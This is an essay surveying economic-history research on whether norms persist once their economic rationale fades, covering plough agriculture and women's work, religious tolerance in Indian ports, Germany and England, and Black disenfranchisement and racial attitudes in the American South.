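Societies that already kept women at home may have been quicker to adopt the plough. To account for this, Alesina and colleagues used the fact that the plough helps more with some crops than others. It is valuable for wheat, barley and rye because farmers have to prepare a lot of land for them quickly. It helps less with sorghum and millet, which need less land and a longer season. The climate and soil of a people's homeland can therefore predict whether they used the plough, and are not a result of their views about women.

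Peoples on land suited to wheat, barley and rye were much more likely to plough, and fewer of their female descendants work. When Alesina and colleagues use only the differences in ploughing predicted by crop suitability, the estimated gap in women's labour force participation grows to 21.6 percentage points. They suggest that the simpler comparison understates the effect because advanced societies were more likely to adopt the plough and are richer today.

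The second half works less well. Land suited to sorghum and millet did not make the plough less common, yet it is associated with women's labour force participation being 19 points higher. The plough cannot explain that, so the type of land probably also affects women's work in some other way. The method is valid only if it does not, and I would therefore give the 21.6 figure little weight.

Alesina and colleagues' estimate of the plough's effect stayed between 9 and 15 points when they allowed for other possible causes. One was private property, which Friedrich Engels blamed and which men monopolised as farming became more intensive. They also allowed for war, oil wealth and communist rule, as in East Germany, all of which could have changed women's work.

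Religion is the hardest alternative explanation to separate from the plough. Allowing for the shares of Catholics, Protestants, Muslims and others cuts the estimate from 12.4 points to 9.9. This could mean that religion is a separate cause, or that it is one of the ways in which the plough had its effect. Boserup thought that the seclusion and veiling of women grew out of plough farming, and Braudel linked the plough's arrival in Mesopotamia to a change from mother goddesses to male gods. If they are right, adjusting for religion removes part of the plough's effect from the estimate.

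The cause matters because, if something other than the plough produced the belief, it may still be present. Ploughs are also still used in some places. Research on India by the economist Eliana Carranza finds that ploughing is still more common on deep, loamy soils, and that women there do less farm work. In such places the original reason for the belief is weaker but still exists.

### The daughters and sons of immigrants

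The plough no longer directly influences people who grew up in American or European cities. Alesina and colleagues studied American-born women whose parents came from abroad. They all lived under American laws and could apply for American jobs, so differences between them are more likely to come from their families.

A woman is 4.4 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force if her father was born in a country whose people all descend from plough users than if none do. The gap is 4.3 points for the mother's country of birth, and 6.2 points when both parents came from the same country. Among married women the gaps are larger, between 9.4 and 13.6 points. A wife is also 4.5 to 6.5 points less likely to work if her husband's parents came from a country whose people descend from plough users. This pattern is more consistent with a belief about how wives should behave than with a difference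 in women's skills.

In a European sample of immigrants' sons and daughters, those whose ancestors farmed with the plough were 7 to 9 percentage points more likely to say that men should come first when jobs are scarce. About a third of the whole sample said so. The link between ancestry and attitudes is fragile, because it shrinks by about half without an adjustment for the current income of the parents' home country.

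The American gap for all women is 35 to 50 per cent of the gap between countries. Alesina and colleagues take this as a rough estimate of how much of the plough's effect works through beliefs, with laws, markets and policies accounting for the rest. Alternatively, beliefs could account for the whole gap between countries, and immigrant families could have lost half or more of it in one generation. The transmission rate would then be between 0.35 and 0.5, and the half-life between 17 and 25 years. The data do not show which reading is closer to the truth. Beliefs may explain only part of the gap, in which case they could last very well, or they may explain all of it and fade quickly once people live somewhere else.

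### When neighbours resemble each other

The most damaging criticism of this research is that a sample of many countries may contain far fewer independent pieces of evidence than it seems to, because neighbouring places tend to be alike in income, religion, climate and much else.

In a hypothetical world of forty countries in four regions, everyone in two of the regions once ploughed and nobody in the other two did. If a coin toss for each region decided whether most of its women work today, ploughing would have no effect on the result. There would still be a one-in-eight chance that the pattern of women's work matched the pattern of past ploughing perfectly, either directly or in reverse. A researcher who treated the forty countries as independent would put the chance of such a match at about one in 550 billion, and would wrongly conclude that the plough must matter.

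Real countries are not identical to their neighbours, but a milder version of the problem remains. *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Kelly, 2019) describes it by comparing each variable to a gently rolling landscape. If you lay one landscape over another, the hills of the first will often fall on the hills or hollows of the second, even though the two are unrelated.

Conley and Kelly (2024), in a later paper also called *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, illustrate this with 250 imaginary towns scattered over a square. They gave each town a random "historical" figure and a random "modern" one, both similar to those of nearby towns. The two sets of figures were unrelated, yet by a standard test the link between them had only a one in 10,000 probability of being that strong by chance. When Conley and Kelly ran the simulation many times, one run in ten produced a link at least as strong.

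Kelly retested the plough result by replacing ancestral plough use with random maps in which neighbouring places have similar values. The random maps explained women's participation better than the plough did in 2, 10 or 15 per cent of runs, depending on how far the similarity between neighbours extended. By the usual 5 per cent standard, the plough result is statistically significant only if that similarity fades over fairly short distances.

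Conley and Kelly's retest is stricter. They calculate *p* values, which give the probability of a link at least as strong as the observed one if the plough had no effect. The original comparison has a *p* value below 0.001. After they adjust for distance from the equator and for broad regions, such as sub-Saharan Africa, it rises to 0.045. This is just under the usual limit of 0.05, but random maps also fall below that limit more than 5% of the time, and measured against them the value is 0.085. With a more flexible adjustment for geographical patterns, it is 0.18 or 0.28, depending on how they calculate the margin of error. Of 30 well-known studies of persistence, only two had *p* values below 0.05 after the same treatment.

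The plough may still have had an effect. Conley and Kelly stress that they are not trying to disprove any single study. The true effect could be large or trivial, and "we just cannot tell with the data at hand".

The original finding can reasonably be defended on two grounds. Alesina and colleagues had already found similar gaps when they left out either sub-Saharan Africa or Europe and the countries Europeans settled, so the result does not rest on a contrast between those two regions. Adjusting for geography can also remove a real effect. Farmers learned to plough from their neighbours, so if the plough changed beliefs, the new beliefs would have followed the same regional lines. Setting aside everything that neighbours have in common leaves much less evidence, and a real effect may no longer be detectable.

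Conley and Kelly also retested only the comparison between countries. Their criticism applies less directly to comparisons of women from different ethnic groups in the same district, or of immigrants' children in the same American state. It still partly applies to the immigrants' children, because their parents came from countries that neighbour one another and may have passed on a general Middle Eastern or West African upbringing, which the plough may have shaped only in part, if at all.

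*Persistence a critical review* (2023), which covers the plough study among others, separates three questions: whether old differences have lasted, whether a particular cause produced them, and whether culture carried them forward. For the plough study, the evidence is weakest that the plough caused the differences in views about women's work. There is better evidence that culture carried them forward, because some of these differences persist among immigrants' children in another country, whatever first caused them.

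### Lasting gaps and changing levels

Even if every estimate were correct, the plough study would show only that differences between groups last. The level of a norm, which matters most for liberal norms, could still change.

Women's employment has risen greatly in many societies that once ploughed. In the United States, 25 per cent of women aged 35 to 44 were in the labour force in 1950 and 46 per cent in 1970. Yet when Alesina and colleagues repeated their comparison of countries using figures from the 1950s and 1960s, they found a gap between plough and non-plough societies much like the one in 2000.

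Both can be true. Suppose 30 per cent of women work in a country of plough descent and 42 per cent work in a country without it. A few decades later, the figures are 58 and 70 per cent. The gap is still 12 points, so plough descent predicts the difference in women's work as well as it did before. But most women in both countries now have jobs, and the old norm no longer keeps them at home.

The decay equation cannot fit both facts with a single transmission rate, because the gap between two countries with the same *x*\* should shrink at the same rate as each country's distance from *x*\*. A gap that hardly changes over forty years implies an *r* close to 1, but the American figures imply a much lower *r*. If the new incentives favoured a job for every woman, the distance from that level fell from 75 points to 54 in twenty years, which gives an *r* of about 0.66 and a half-life of 42 years.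 Any lower *x*\* would make the half-life shorter.

It is more realistic to divide the level in each country into two parts:

*x*(*t*) = *m*(*t*) + *d*(*t*)

The first part, *m*(*t*), is common to all countries and follows current conditions, such as the demand for office workers. The second, *d*(*t*), is the country's inherited deviation from the rest. Subtracting one country's level from another's cancels out *m*(*t*), so the plough study can only measure how long *d*(*t*) lasts. Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn do not claim more than this, and in a summary for general readers they warn against concluding that only history matters.

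Full automation would mainly affect *m*(*t*), because it would weaken the labour incentive in every country that adopted it. Suppose that belief in votes for all falls from 90 to 45 per cent of people in one country and from 75 to 30 per cent in another. The first country would still be the more liberal of the two, so a future economist could truthfully report that its traditions had survived automation, even though most of its people no longer believed in votes for all.

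The history of women's work suggests that employment levels can change within decades when there is money to be made. Claudia Goldin and Kenneth Sokoloff found an early example in the north-eastern United States. In the first half of the nineteenth century, women and children there were of little use on farms, so they went to work in the new factories in large numbers. On Boserup's account, this farming custom should have kept women at home, but it made them cheap to hire.

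There are two reasons to expect liberal norms to fade more slowly than this. First, employment is behaviour, which can change before beliefs do. A family may need a second wage while husband and wife both still think she should be at home. Second, many women wanted paid work and many families wanted the income, so a large part of the population gained by giving up the old norm, whereas most people would lose by giving up the right to vote or the protection of the courts.

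## Tolerance of religious minorities after their trade was no longer needed

Religious tolerance is closer to the liberal norms than beliefs about women's work are, because a minority's safety depends on it. In medieval India, Germany and England, the majority tolerated a religious minority partly because it supplied a service others could not easily provide, which was shipping in Indian ports and credit in Germany and England. All three minorities later lost this position. The Indian ports stayed unusually peaceful for centuries. In Germany, persecution of Jews shifted towards Protestant cities within about a hundred years, and in England the king expelled all Jews from the country.

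### Muslim shippers in Hindu ports

From about the eighth century to the seventeenth, Muslims dominated the sea trade between India and the Middle East. The pilgrimage to Mecca was also the world's largest textile market, and only Muslims could enter the city, so Hindus with cloth to sell relied on Muslim shippers. *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance* (Jha 2013) argues that this reliance gave people in the ports, unlike people elsewhere, a reason to keep the peace. In 1026 the Afghan ruler Mahmud of Ghazni sacked the Hindu pilgrimage centre of Somnath and killed many of its inhabitants. Yet in 1262 the authorities of Somnath's rebuilt temple granted land to a Muslim trader from Hormuz so that he would settle in the neighbouring port.

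The argument starts from what an attacker would gain and lose. By driving out a rival weaver, a weaver takes his property and is rid of a competitor. If he drives out the town's only shipper instead, he still gains property but can no longer sell cloth abroad. Suppose that the attack brings in 60 at once, trade with the shipper is worth 10 a year, and the weaver values each year's gains at 0.9 times those of the year before. All future trade is then worth 90, so he would lose more than he gained by attacking. If a second shipper arrives and losing the first would reduce the gains from trade by only 2 a year, the weaver would give up future trade worth 18 to gain 60, so he would be better off attacking.

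For peace to last, the majority must also be unable to seize or copy whatever makes the minority useful, and the profits must not stay in a few hands. Muslim traders met the first condition because their advantage was a network of contacts, which nobody could steal. They met the second because any Muslim could follow the pilgrim routes and start trading, so competition kept their prices down. The weaker group must also be able to credibly threaten to leave or stop work, a condition Jha discusses in *What prevents Hindu-Muslim conflict*, an interview on the podcast Rocking Our Priors.

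Portuguese ships reached the Indian Ocean in 1498, and the Dutch and English followed. By the early eighteenth century Muslims no longer dominated the trade, and many of the old ports had lost their commercial importance. Jha counted the riots between Hindus and Muslims from 1850 to 1950, a period that began well over a century after this decline.

| Towns | Number of towns | At least one riot | Average number of riots |
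|---|---|---|---|
| Medieval ports | 59 | 10% | 0.14 |
| Towns with a natural harbour that were not medieval ports | 53 | 17% | 0.93 |
| All towns that were not medieval ports | 476 | 42% | 1.12 |

The medieval ports were poorer and more religiously mixed than the other towns, and both traits are usually associated with more violence. After adjusting for geography, Jha estimates that the ports had about a fifth as many riots as similar towns and were about 25 percentage points less likely to have had any riots.

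The middle row of the table shows that towns with a harbour that never became medieval ports were also fairly peaceful. Nine of the 53 had a riot, compared with six of the 59 ports, so part of the gap between ports and other towns may come from being on the coast. Muslim traders may also have chosen towns that were already friendly. To address this, Jha compares towns that became ports because they had a sheltered inlet with similar towns that had none. The results also suggest that ports were more peaceful, but most of those for the chance of any riot are too imprecise to be much help. As in the plough study, the evidence is weakened because many of the places are near each other and so are not independent.

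Two further comparisons make the coast a less likely explanation. Towns that were overseas ports in 1907 had no fewer riots than similar towns. Silt had closed the harbours of 13 medieval ports to overseas ships by 1901, yet most of the estimates for these towns are close to those for medieval ports in general. Sea trade in the colonial period therefore cannot have kept them peaceful.

### What replaced the sea trade

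The ports' advantage shrank after independence. Among 405 towns in present-day India, medieval ports had 89 per cent fewer riots than similar towns between 1850 and 1950, and 61 per cent fewer between 1950 and 1995. If the advantage decayed steadily between the midpoints of those periods, its half-life would be about 135 years. Any decline between 1700 and 1900 must have been much slower, with a half-life of more than a thousand years, because the ports cannot have had more than 100 per cent fewer riots in 1700.

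The decay was uneven. Mass religious politics began in the 1920s, and the partition of India and Pakistan in 1947 forced 17.9 million people to move. The half-life also depends on whether we measure the gap in total riots or in riots per year. The ports had about 1.7 fewer riots each than similar towns in the first hundred years, and about 1.8 fewer in the next 45. The gap in riots per year therefore more than doubled, because riots had become more common.

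Jha credits the long peace to local organisations that grew up around the trade and survived it. Some kept Hindus and Muslims in different occupations, for example by restricting apprenticeships to one group. In some ports, Hindu communities cast out members who went to sea, which left shipping to Muslims. Other organisations shared profits or dealt with crises. Merchant guilds in Gujarat, in western India, petitioned rulers together when someone threatened one religious group. Peace committees, business associations and joint ventures later took on similar work.

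His main example is the Bohras, a community of Shia Muslim traders with a long-standing centre in the Gujarati port of Surat. They pay for clinics that also serve non-Bohras, and help people of all religions after disasters and riots. Their spiritual leader can decide what work they do. One Bohra told the ethnographer Jonah Blank that his brother had wanted to sell food instead of hardware, but the leader told him to stay in hardware. Bohras often work in trades that caste Hindus customarily avoid, so they seldom compete with their Hindu neighbours.

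Ahmadabad, less than 140 miles away, has a similar share of Muslims but a different history. Muslim rulers founded it as a capital, and Hindu and Muslim craftsmen competed to sell to the court. Each caste and religious group lived in its own walled enclosure and barred the gates at night. In the Gujarat riots of 2002, Ahmadabad had 24 days of violence and more than 324 deaths. Gujarat's medieval ports were 25 percentage points less likely than similar towns to have a riot.

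A household survey from 2005 suggests that Surat is not unique. In districts whose main town was a medieval port, Muslims made up about 18 per cent of the urban population but almost 40 per cent of small traders. Muslims there were about as wealthy as their non-Muslim neighbours, whereas Muslims in other towns were poorer. Muslims in the port districts were also 7 percentage points less likely than those in other towns to say that there was a lot of conflict where they lived.

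Tolerance in the ports therefore still had some economic support after the sea trade declined, because Hindus and Muslims found other ways to be useful to each other. The tolerance could also be narrow. A Bohra in Surat told Jha that people in a mostly Hindu neighbourhood had refused to rent him a flat because he was Muslim, then welcomed him when he said he was a Bohra. They seem to have trusted Bohras without believing that Muslims in general deserved equal treatment. The ports are therefore better evidence for how long useful arrangements last than for how long a belief in equal rights would.

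### Protestant competition and old hatreds in Germany

Most Jews in late medieval German cities made their living from moneylending. The Catholic Church forbade Christians to lend at interest, but from 1215 it in effect let Jews do so at moderate rates. Guilds kept Jews out of many other trades. Some Christians charged interest anyway, openly or covertly, so Jews never had a complete monopoly.

After the Reformation began in 1517, this division of labour weakened in Protestant areas. Martin Luther disliked interest but tolerated it in practice, and Protestant schooling gave more Christians the skills that banking required. But Catholic leaders reaffirmed the ban on charging interest. Becker and Pascali (2019), in *Religion, Division of Labor, and Conflict*, use this split as a natural experiment.

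Becker and Pascali's 2018 draft covers 1,298 cities and records whether residents or rulers killed or expelled Jews in each century from 1300 to 1700. On average, this happened in 13 per cent of cities per century. Persecution became rarer over the four centuries, but in the sixteenth it increased in Protestant cities and overtook the Catholic level. They compare the change in Protestant cities with the change in Catholic ones, so that any permanent difference between cities cancels out. The chance of persecution in a given century rose by 5.2 percentage points in Protestant cities relative to Catholic ones. The estimate hardly changes when they allow for schools, wars or population.

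They found the same shift in books. Among 88,457 works printed in German cities between 1450 and 1600, both the number and the share of anti-Jewish titles rose in Protestant areas relative to Catholic ones. They identified these works by their titles, using a program trained on 201 known anti-Jewish books.

Most of the relative increase in persecution in Protestant cities came from those where Jews had been moneylenders before the Reformation, about a quarter of the sample. This supports the competition explanation over an obvious alternative, Luther's preaching, which should have increased persecution in Protestant cities whatever Jews did for a living. It doesn't settle the matter, because the pamphlet Luther wrote late in life, urging rulers to burn synagogues and drive the Jews out, also attacked moneylending. Becker and Pascali accept that some readers may have directed their anger at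 lenders in particular.

The sources often date events only to a century, so we can't calculate a half-life for tolerance, but the effects seem to have lasted. In Prussia, Jews had a smaller share of banking in Protestant counties than in Catholic ones in 1882, and anti-Semitic parties did better in the Protestant counties in the 1890s elections.

Hatred of Jews could itself last for centuries. During the Black Death of 1348–50, people in many German towns blamed Jews for the plague and massacred them, while other towns left their Jews alone. *Persecution Perpetuated* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2012) found that the towns with massacres saw more violence against Jews in the 1920s and gave more votes to the Nazi Party. After 1933 they also had higher deportation rates, and their residents wrote more letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*.

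If a difference halves every 100 years, less than 2 per cent of it is left after six centuries. For a quarter to survive that long, the half-life would have to be 300 years. Either parents in these towns were exceptionally successful at passing on their hatred, or something local, such as sermons or a town's stories about itself, kept renewing it. Neighbouring towns also resemble each other for many reasons, so the link may be weaker than it looks.

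The persistence was weaker in cities with a lot of trade or immigration. Trade may have given people a reason to get on with outsiders, as in the Indian ports, or newcomers without the local tradition may have diluted it. Governments could also change beliefs much faster than families did. Becker and Pascali cite later work by the same two economists, who found that Nazi indoctrination between 1933 and 1945 still had a large effect on Germans' beliefs about Jews in 1996 and 2006, more than 50 years after it ended.

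### The expulsion from England in 1290

In the mid-thirteenth century, England had perhaps 3,000 to 5,000 Jews in a population of about four million, and they lived largely from lending money. *The political economy of expulsion* (Koyama 2010) explains how the Crown profited from this lending through an office, the Exchequer of the Jewry. In 1190 a mob that included indebted landowners massacred the Jews of York and tried to burn the records of their loans. The Crown responded by requiring lenders to register every loan and keep a copy in an official chest, which made the debts safer and also let the king see exactly how much he could take.

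Henry III benefited from taxing Jewish lenders lightly enough for them to go on lending. In the 1230s he usually demanded about £3,000 at a time and gave them several years to pay. Then he ran short of money for his wars and demanded £13,333 in 1241 and £40,000 in 1244, which ruined many of the richest lenders. Others had to call in loans early or sell them cheaply to courtiers, who seized the borrowers' land. Landowners turned against the lending system, and during the civil war of the 1260s rebels massacred Jews in several towns and destroyed the chests that held the loan records.

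In 1275 Parliament offered Edward I a better source of revenue, a tax on wool, and in return he banned Jewish moneylending. Many Jews kept lending because they had few other ways to earn a living, and Edward had a reputation for breaking promises. When he needed money again in 1290, he convinced Parliament that he would not revive the old system by expelling the Jews, and it granted him a tax assessed at £116,346. The expulsion came 49 years, or about two generations, after the first of Henry's ruinous demands.

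Koyama calculates that Edward gained little from the property he seized when he expelled the Jews, and argues that they were still worth more to him as taxpayers. Edward stopped protecting them because parliament would pay him more to remove them. They also couldn't threaten to leave, the leverage that mattered in the Indian ports, because Henry III had forbidden them to go. When Elias of London, a leader of the community, asked permission to leave in 1254, Henry refused.

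Religious hostility probably also played a part. *Banishing Usury* (Dorin, 2015) describes how, from the mid-thirteenth century onwards, rulers across western Europe repeatedly expelled foreign moneylenders, most of them Christians from northern Italy. The Church ordered such expulsions from 1274. This suggests a wider revulsion against lending at interest, which an explanation based only on royal revenue would miss. But revulsion alone cannot explain why Henry III stopped Jews from leaving, or why French kings kept changing their minds. *Jewish Communities, Conditional Toleration, and Rent-Seeking* (Johnson and Koyama, 2019) describes how the king's men surrounded every Jewish home in France on a single morning in July 1306. The French Crown let Jews return about a decade later, then expelled them again in 1394.

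### Why tolerance lasted in some places

Shared organisations helped in the Indian ports, but they are not enough to explain why tolerance lasted there. Ahmadabad had about forty guilds, which also settled disputes between groups, yet it became notorious for riots. In England, two Christians and two Jews held the keys to each chest of loan records, but this arrangement served the king, and his subjects had little reason to defend it. Surat's organisations provided clinics, business partners and help after disasters to people on both sides, so both would have lost something if the organisations had broken down.

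New competition explains more, because it fits both the rise in persecution in Protestant Germany and the riots in Indian towns on inland trade routes. Hindus in those towns could copy Muslim networks by dividing a long journey into short stages, and the towns had about 1.4 times as many riots as similar ones. The ports avoided this because Europeans took over the sea trade, so local Hindus and Muslims both lost business but did not become rivals. England fits less well, because the Italian bankers who lent to the king served only a small elite, and Koyama doubts that they directly displaced Jewish lenders.

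Dependence on one ruler best explains how suddenly tolerance could end. Edward I could remove the Jews' only protection with a single edict. Jews also bought protection from rulers in both Catholic and Protestant areas of Germany, so dependence made them vulnerable in both but cannot explain the gap between the two. In India, tolerance may have lasted longer where Muslims depended less on a ruler. A medieval port's chance of having a riot between 1850 and 1950 was about 8 percentage points lower for each century less it had spent under Muslim rule. Jha's explanation is that Muslims who could not rely on a ruler of their own religion had to build local arrangements that would last. However, he finds no such pattern in the number of riots, so this evidence is only suggestive.

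Representative government did not protect the English Jews either. Magna Carta and parliament gave landowners more power over the king, which they used against a minority that had no say in either. Elected legislatures did the same when they excluded Black Southerners by law. Citizens facing full automation would start from a stronger position, because they would already have the vote. They would become more like the English Jews if the government got its taxes from a few owners of machines and needed only their consent. The Indian ports are a more hopeful precedent, but minorities there stayed safe partly by finding new ways to be useful, and full automation would leave very few of those.

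## Slavery, cotton machines and racial attitudes in the American South

Rulers and owners who needed people's labour have often used force to get it instead of granting rights. Domar (1969), in *The Causes of Slavery*, traced Russian serfdom to a shortage of peasants. From the late fifteenth century the Muscovite state needed larger armies than its taxes could support, so it gave its soldiers estates and expected the peasants there to support them. Then conquests along the Volga opened better soil to farming, and many peasants left the central regions. Landowners competed for those who stayed. The government gradually abolished the peasants' right to move, and by the mid-seventeenth century they were serfs.

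If a family can grow 100 sacks of grain on free land, nobody will work for a landlord for less than 100 sacks, and at that wage the landlord has nothing left. Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work can never all exist together, though any two of them can. He expected serfdom to end once the population had grown so large that free labourers would work for bare subsistence. Owning workers would then save a landlord almost nothing, and they would become "free provided they stay poor".

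### When scarce workers gain freedom and when they lose it

Western Europe is the obvious counterexample to Domar's hypothesis that scarce labour encourages coercion. VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion* recounts the objection that serfdom declined after the Black Death, even though labour had become scarcer, because peasants could move to vacant holdings. Domar admitted that his hypothesis did little to explain this. He suggested that English landlords who had lost many peasants wanted peasants to be free to move, while landlords who had lost few did not, so they could not unite to restore serfdom.

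Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, explain both outcomes with one model. A worker's *outside option* is what he could get by leaving. An employer can make leaving worse by spending money on "guns", the model's term for guards, friendly courts and other means of force. If a worker could earn 70 elsewhere but would suffer a punishment as bad as losing 30, he will accept any terms worth at least 40.

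Scarce labour then has two opposing effects on coercion. It raises the price of what workers produce, so employers want more effort from each of them. In the model, employers reward success, and force lets them pay less for each success. People who work harder succeed more often, so force is more profitable when effort is high. But scarcity also improves workers' outside options, which makes force less profitable. Coercion increases only if scarcity raises the price of output by more than it raises outside options. Acemoglu and Wolitzky think the price effect was stronger in Eastern Europe, where serfdom spread as the population fell, while outside options seem to have mattered more in England, where peasants had other places to go.

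Their model also helps explain why employers use force mainly for low-skill work that depends on effort, and seldom for work that requires care or job-specific skills. So industrial workers probably got more of their bargaining power from their skills and from being able to work for other employers than from being able to withhold effort.

### How Black Southerners lost the vote

After slavery ended in 1865, Southern planters still needed the same workers. Enslaved people had numbered about four million in 1860, or 32 per cent of the region's population. Planters now had to pay them, and many freed people preferred to farm for themselves. Landowners responded by restricting the alternatives to plantation work. Vagrancy laws punished people for being unemployed, anti-enticement laws stopped employers from luring away one another's workers, and Ku Klux Klan violence kept people on the plantations.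 In *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages*, Dippel, Greif and Trefler model a similar strategy on 14 sugar islands in the British West Indies after emancipation in 1838, in which planters lobbied governments to evict and jail smallholders who squatted on land.

For a time, Black men in the South also had the vote. Congress forced the defeated states to enfranchise them in 1867, during the military occupation known as Reconstruction, and in 1868 Black members held 74 of the 128 seats in South Carolina's legislature. The Fifteenth Amendment banned racial restrictions on voting in 1870. *Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South* (Naidu, 2012) reports that turnout among eligible Black men was still 75 per cent in Louisiana and 78 per cent in South Carolina in 1876.

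Reconstruction ended in 1877. Over the next 13 years white Democrats used violence and fraud against Black voters but passed few laws to exclude them, and in 1888 more than 60 per cent of the Southern electorate still voted. In 1890 Southern senators blocked a bill to protect Black voting rights, and Mississippi adopted a new constitution with a poll tax and a literacy test. By 1908 all eleven former Confederate states had such restrictions. Gray and Jenkins (2024), in *Estimating Disenfranchisement in US Elections, 1870–1970*, find that turnout in presidential elections between 1904 and 1948 averaged under 26 per cent in the South and 67 per cent elsewhere.

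The fall could be abrupt. According to the history site 64 Parishes, new registration laws in Louisiana cut the number of Black voters on the rolls from 130,344 in 1897 to 12,902 in 1898, and the number of white voters from 164,088 to 74,133. The Equal Justice Initiative, a civil rights organisation, puts the number of Black voters at about 5,000 in 1900 and 1,000 in 1904.

None of these laws mentioned race. A poll tax cost one or two dollars a year, roughly $30 to $60 in 2022 prices, and voters had to pay it months in advance and keep the receipt. Local registrars decided who passed literacy tests. Louisiana's Understanding Clause let registrars decide whether an applicant had correctly explained a passage of the constitution. *Suppressing Black Votes* (Keele, Cubbison and White, 2021) finds that Black registration fell by nearly 30 percentage points in the parishes that used the clause,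 while white registration hardly changed.

Black Southerners lost the vote while the region's main industry still depended on their work. That refutes the simplest version of the labour argument, in which being needed is enough to protect people's rights. It is less clear that planters took away the vote *because* they needed labour. Naidu compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of state borders, where one state had restricted voting and the other had not. Restrictions raised the value of farmland by 3.5 per cent, and he estimates that landowners gained 12 per cent while Black workers lost the equivalent of at least 15 per cent of their annual income. But the Black population of the restricted counties fell by 4 per cent, which planters short of workers would not have wanted. The landowners' gain seems to have come largely from lower taxes and lower public spending. Black schools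 lost between 10 and 23 per cent of their teachers per child, while white schools lost no significant number.

Party competition was another motive. In the 1880s, Republicans and independents won between a third and a half of the vote in elections for governor, and Democratic leaders feared that a white rival would win with Black support.

Most white Southerners had never believed that Black men should vote, so this episode does not measure how fast a liberal norm decays. Northern troops had imposed Black suffrage. It survived in weakened form for 13 years after they left and was almost gone after 31. It came back only when the federal government intervened again, with a constitutional amendment against poll taxes in 1964 and the Voting Rights Act in 1965. The Supreme Court weakened that act in 2013 and again in 2026.

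### Slavery in 1860 and white opinion today

The South can also be used to measure how long a norm lasts after the labour motive for it has gone, although the norm here is white supremacy, not a liberal one. *The Political Legacy of American Slavery* (Acharya, Blackwell and Sen, 2016) matched the share of each county's population that was enslaved in 1860 to surveys of more than 40,000 white Southerners between 2006 and 2011. The study compared counties within the same state and adjusted for conditions in 1860, such as farm values, inequality in landholding, railways and the number of free Black residents.

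White residents of counties where slavery was more common are more conservative on race. Where the enslaved share was 20 percentage points higher, the share of whites who now call themselves Democrats is 2.3 points lower and the share who support affirmative action is 3 points lower. Whites there also score 0.08 higher on a five-point scale of racial resentment, which measures, for example, agreement that Black people should work their way up without special favours, as other minorities did. In a smaller survey from 1984 to 1998, whites rated their feelings towards each race from 0 to 100, and the gap in favour of whites was 7 points larger in these counties.

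Harvard Magazine's *Harvard researchers discuss Southern politics' roots in slavery* compares Greenwood, Mississippi, where 68 per cent of people were enslaved in 1860, with Asheville, North Carolina, where 15 per cent were. A difference of that size is associated with a noticeable but modest drop of 6 or 7 percentage points in the share of white residents who are Democrats. The enslaved share accounts for only 6.5 per cent of the variation in white party loyalty between counties. The publisher's summary of *Deep Roots* (2018), by Acharya, Blackwell and Sen, calls white Southerners' present views "a direct consequence" of slaveholding. The article traces differences between counties to slavery "in part", which fits the numbers better.

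The differences in voting seem to have arisen after slavery ended. In presidential elections before the Civil War, counties with many enslaved people voted much like other counties. In 1851, candidates for governor in Georgia and Mississippi disagreed over whether to accept a national compromise on slavery, and the moderates did at least as well in the counties with the most enslaved people as elsewhere. The gap opened after Reconstruction and peaked as states completed their voting restrictions. Lynchings follow a similar pattern. Between 1882 and 1930, counties where the enslaved share of the population had been 10 percentage points higher had almost two more lynchings of Black people per 100,000 residents.

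Acharya and colleagues argue that emancipation gave white elites in these counties two reasons to encourage racial hostility: Black residents could now outvote them or leave. The evidence cannot separate the two reasons, because the counties with the most Black workers also had the most potential Black voters.

To find out whether parents passed these attitudes on, Acharya and colleagues used a survey of 241 Southern pupils, who were interviewed along with their parents in 1965, in their last year of high school, and then followed until 1997. Pupils whose parents felt much warmer towards whites than towards Black people tended to feel the same way, and the correlation was still there when the pupils were about 50. Acharya and colleagues accept that schools, churches and neighbours could also produce such a correlation. The legacy of slavery is also as strong among whites born after the Voting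 Rights Act as among older ones. If that is right, the transmission rate between these generations was close to 1.

### Other explanations for the pattern

The present Black share of the population does not seem to explain slavery's estimated effect on white opinion. White people may become more conservative when they live among many Black people, and the enslaved share in 1860 has a correlation of 0.77 with the Black share in 2000. Yet when Acharya and colleagues hold the present Black share constant, the estimated effect of slavery gets slightly larger. This check is flawed because slavery itself helped determine where Black people live today. The researchers therefore also estimate the influence of the present Black share separately, subtract it from white opinion, and relate what remains to slavery. The result is almost the same as the original estimate.

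Migration is harder to rule out. Tolerant whites may have left the old plantation counties, and hostile ones may have moved in. Acharya and colleagues found that people who left or entered these counties between 1935 and 1940 differed from their neighbours in the same ways as migrants elsewhere did. But this covers only five years out of 150, and the census did not record migrants' views on race.

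Counties with many slaves may also have differed from others in ways that no census recorded. Acharya and colleagues dealt with this much as the plough study did, using only the differences in slavery predicted by how well a county's soil and climate suited cotton. Their estimates of slavery's effect grew by between 40 and 120 per cent. To test whether cotton land affects opinion in some other way, they looked at the North, where slavery was illegal, and found that such land had little effect on opinion, or the opposite effect. This is evidence against the idea that cotton land affects opinion just by making a county rural. It cannot rule out an effect of the cotton economy that followed slavery, because the North did not have one. Land suited to cotton kept Southern planters dependent on cheap Black labour until well into the twentieth century, so the estimates may also include the effect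 of those later decades.

### Where tractors came early

Cotton needed a lot of hand labour until the 1930s, when Southern farmers began to replace mules with tractors. Mechanical cotton pickers became widespread only after 1940. If whites had kept up racial hostility partly to hold down wages and stop workers from leaving, it should have faded sooner where tractors arrived sooner.

Acharya and colleagues tested this using the growth in tractors per acre in each county between 1930 and 1940. In counties with no growth, a 10-point higher enslaved share is associated with a 1.8-point lower share of white people who identify as Democrats today. In counties with rapid growth (the 90th percentile), they report a difference of only 0.2 points, although their published coefficients imply a figure closer to 0.5. Slavery's association with white people's views on affirmative action and with racial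 resentment is also less than half as large in those counties.

They consider two other explanations. Tractors drove Black workers away, so whites may have become more tolerant because they had fewer Black neighbours. But the legacy of slavery was no weaker in counties where the Black share of the population fell most. Alternatively, farmers in more tolerant counties may have been quicker to buy tractors. But growth in tractor use was unrelated to earlier lynchings or to the wage gap between Black and white workers, and many counties mechanised early because the Mississippi flood of 1927 had disrupted their farming.

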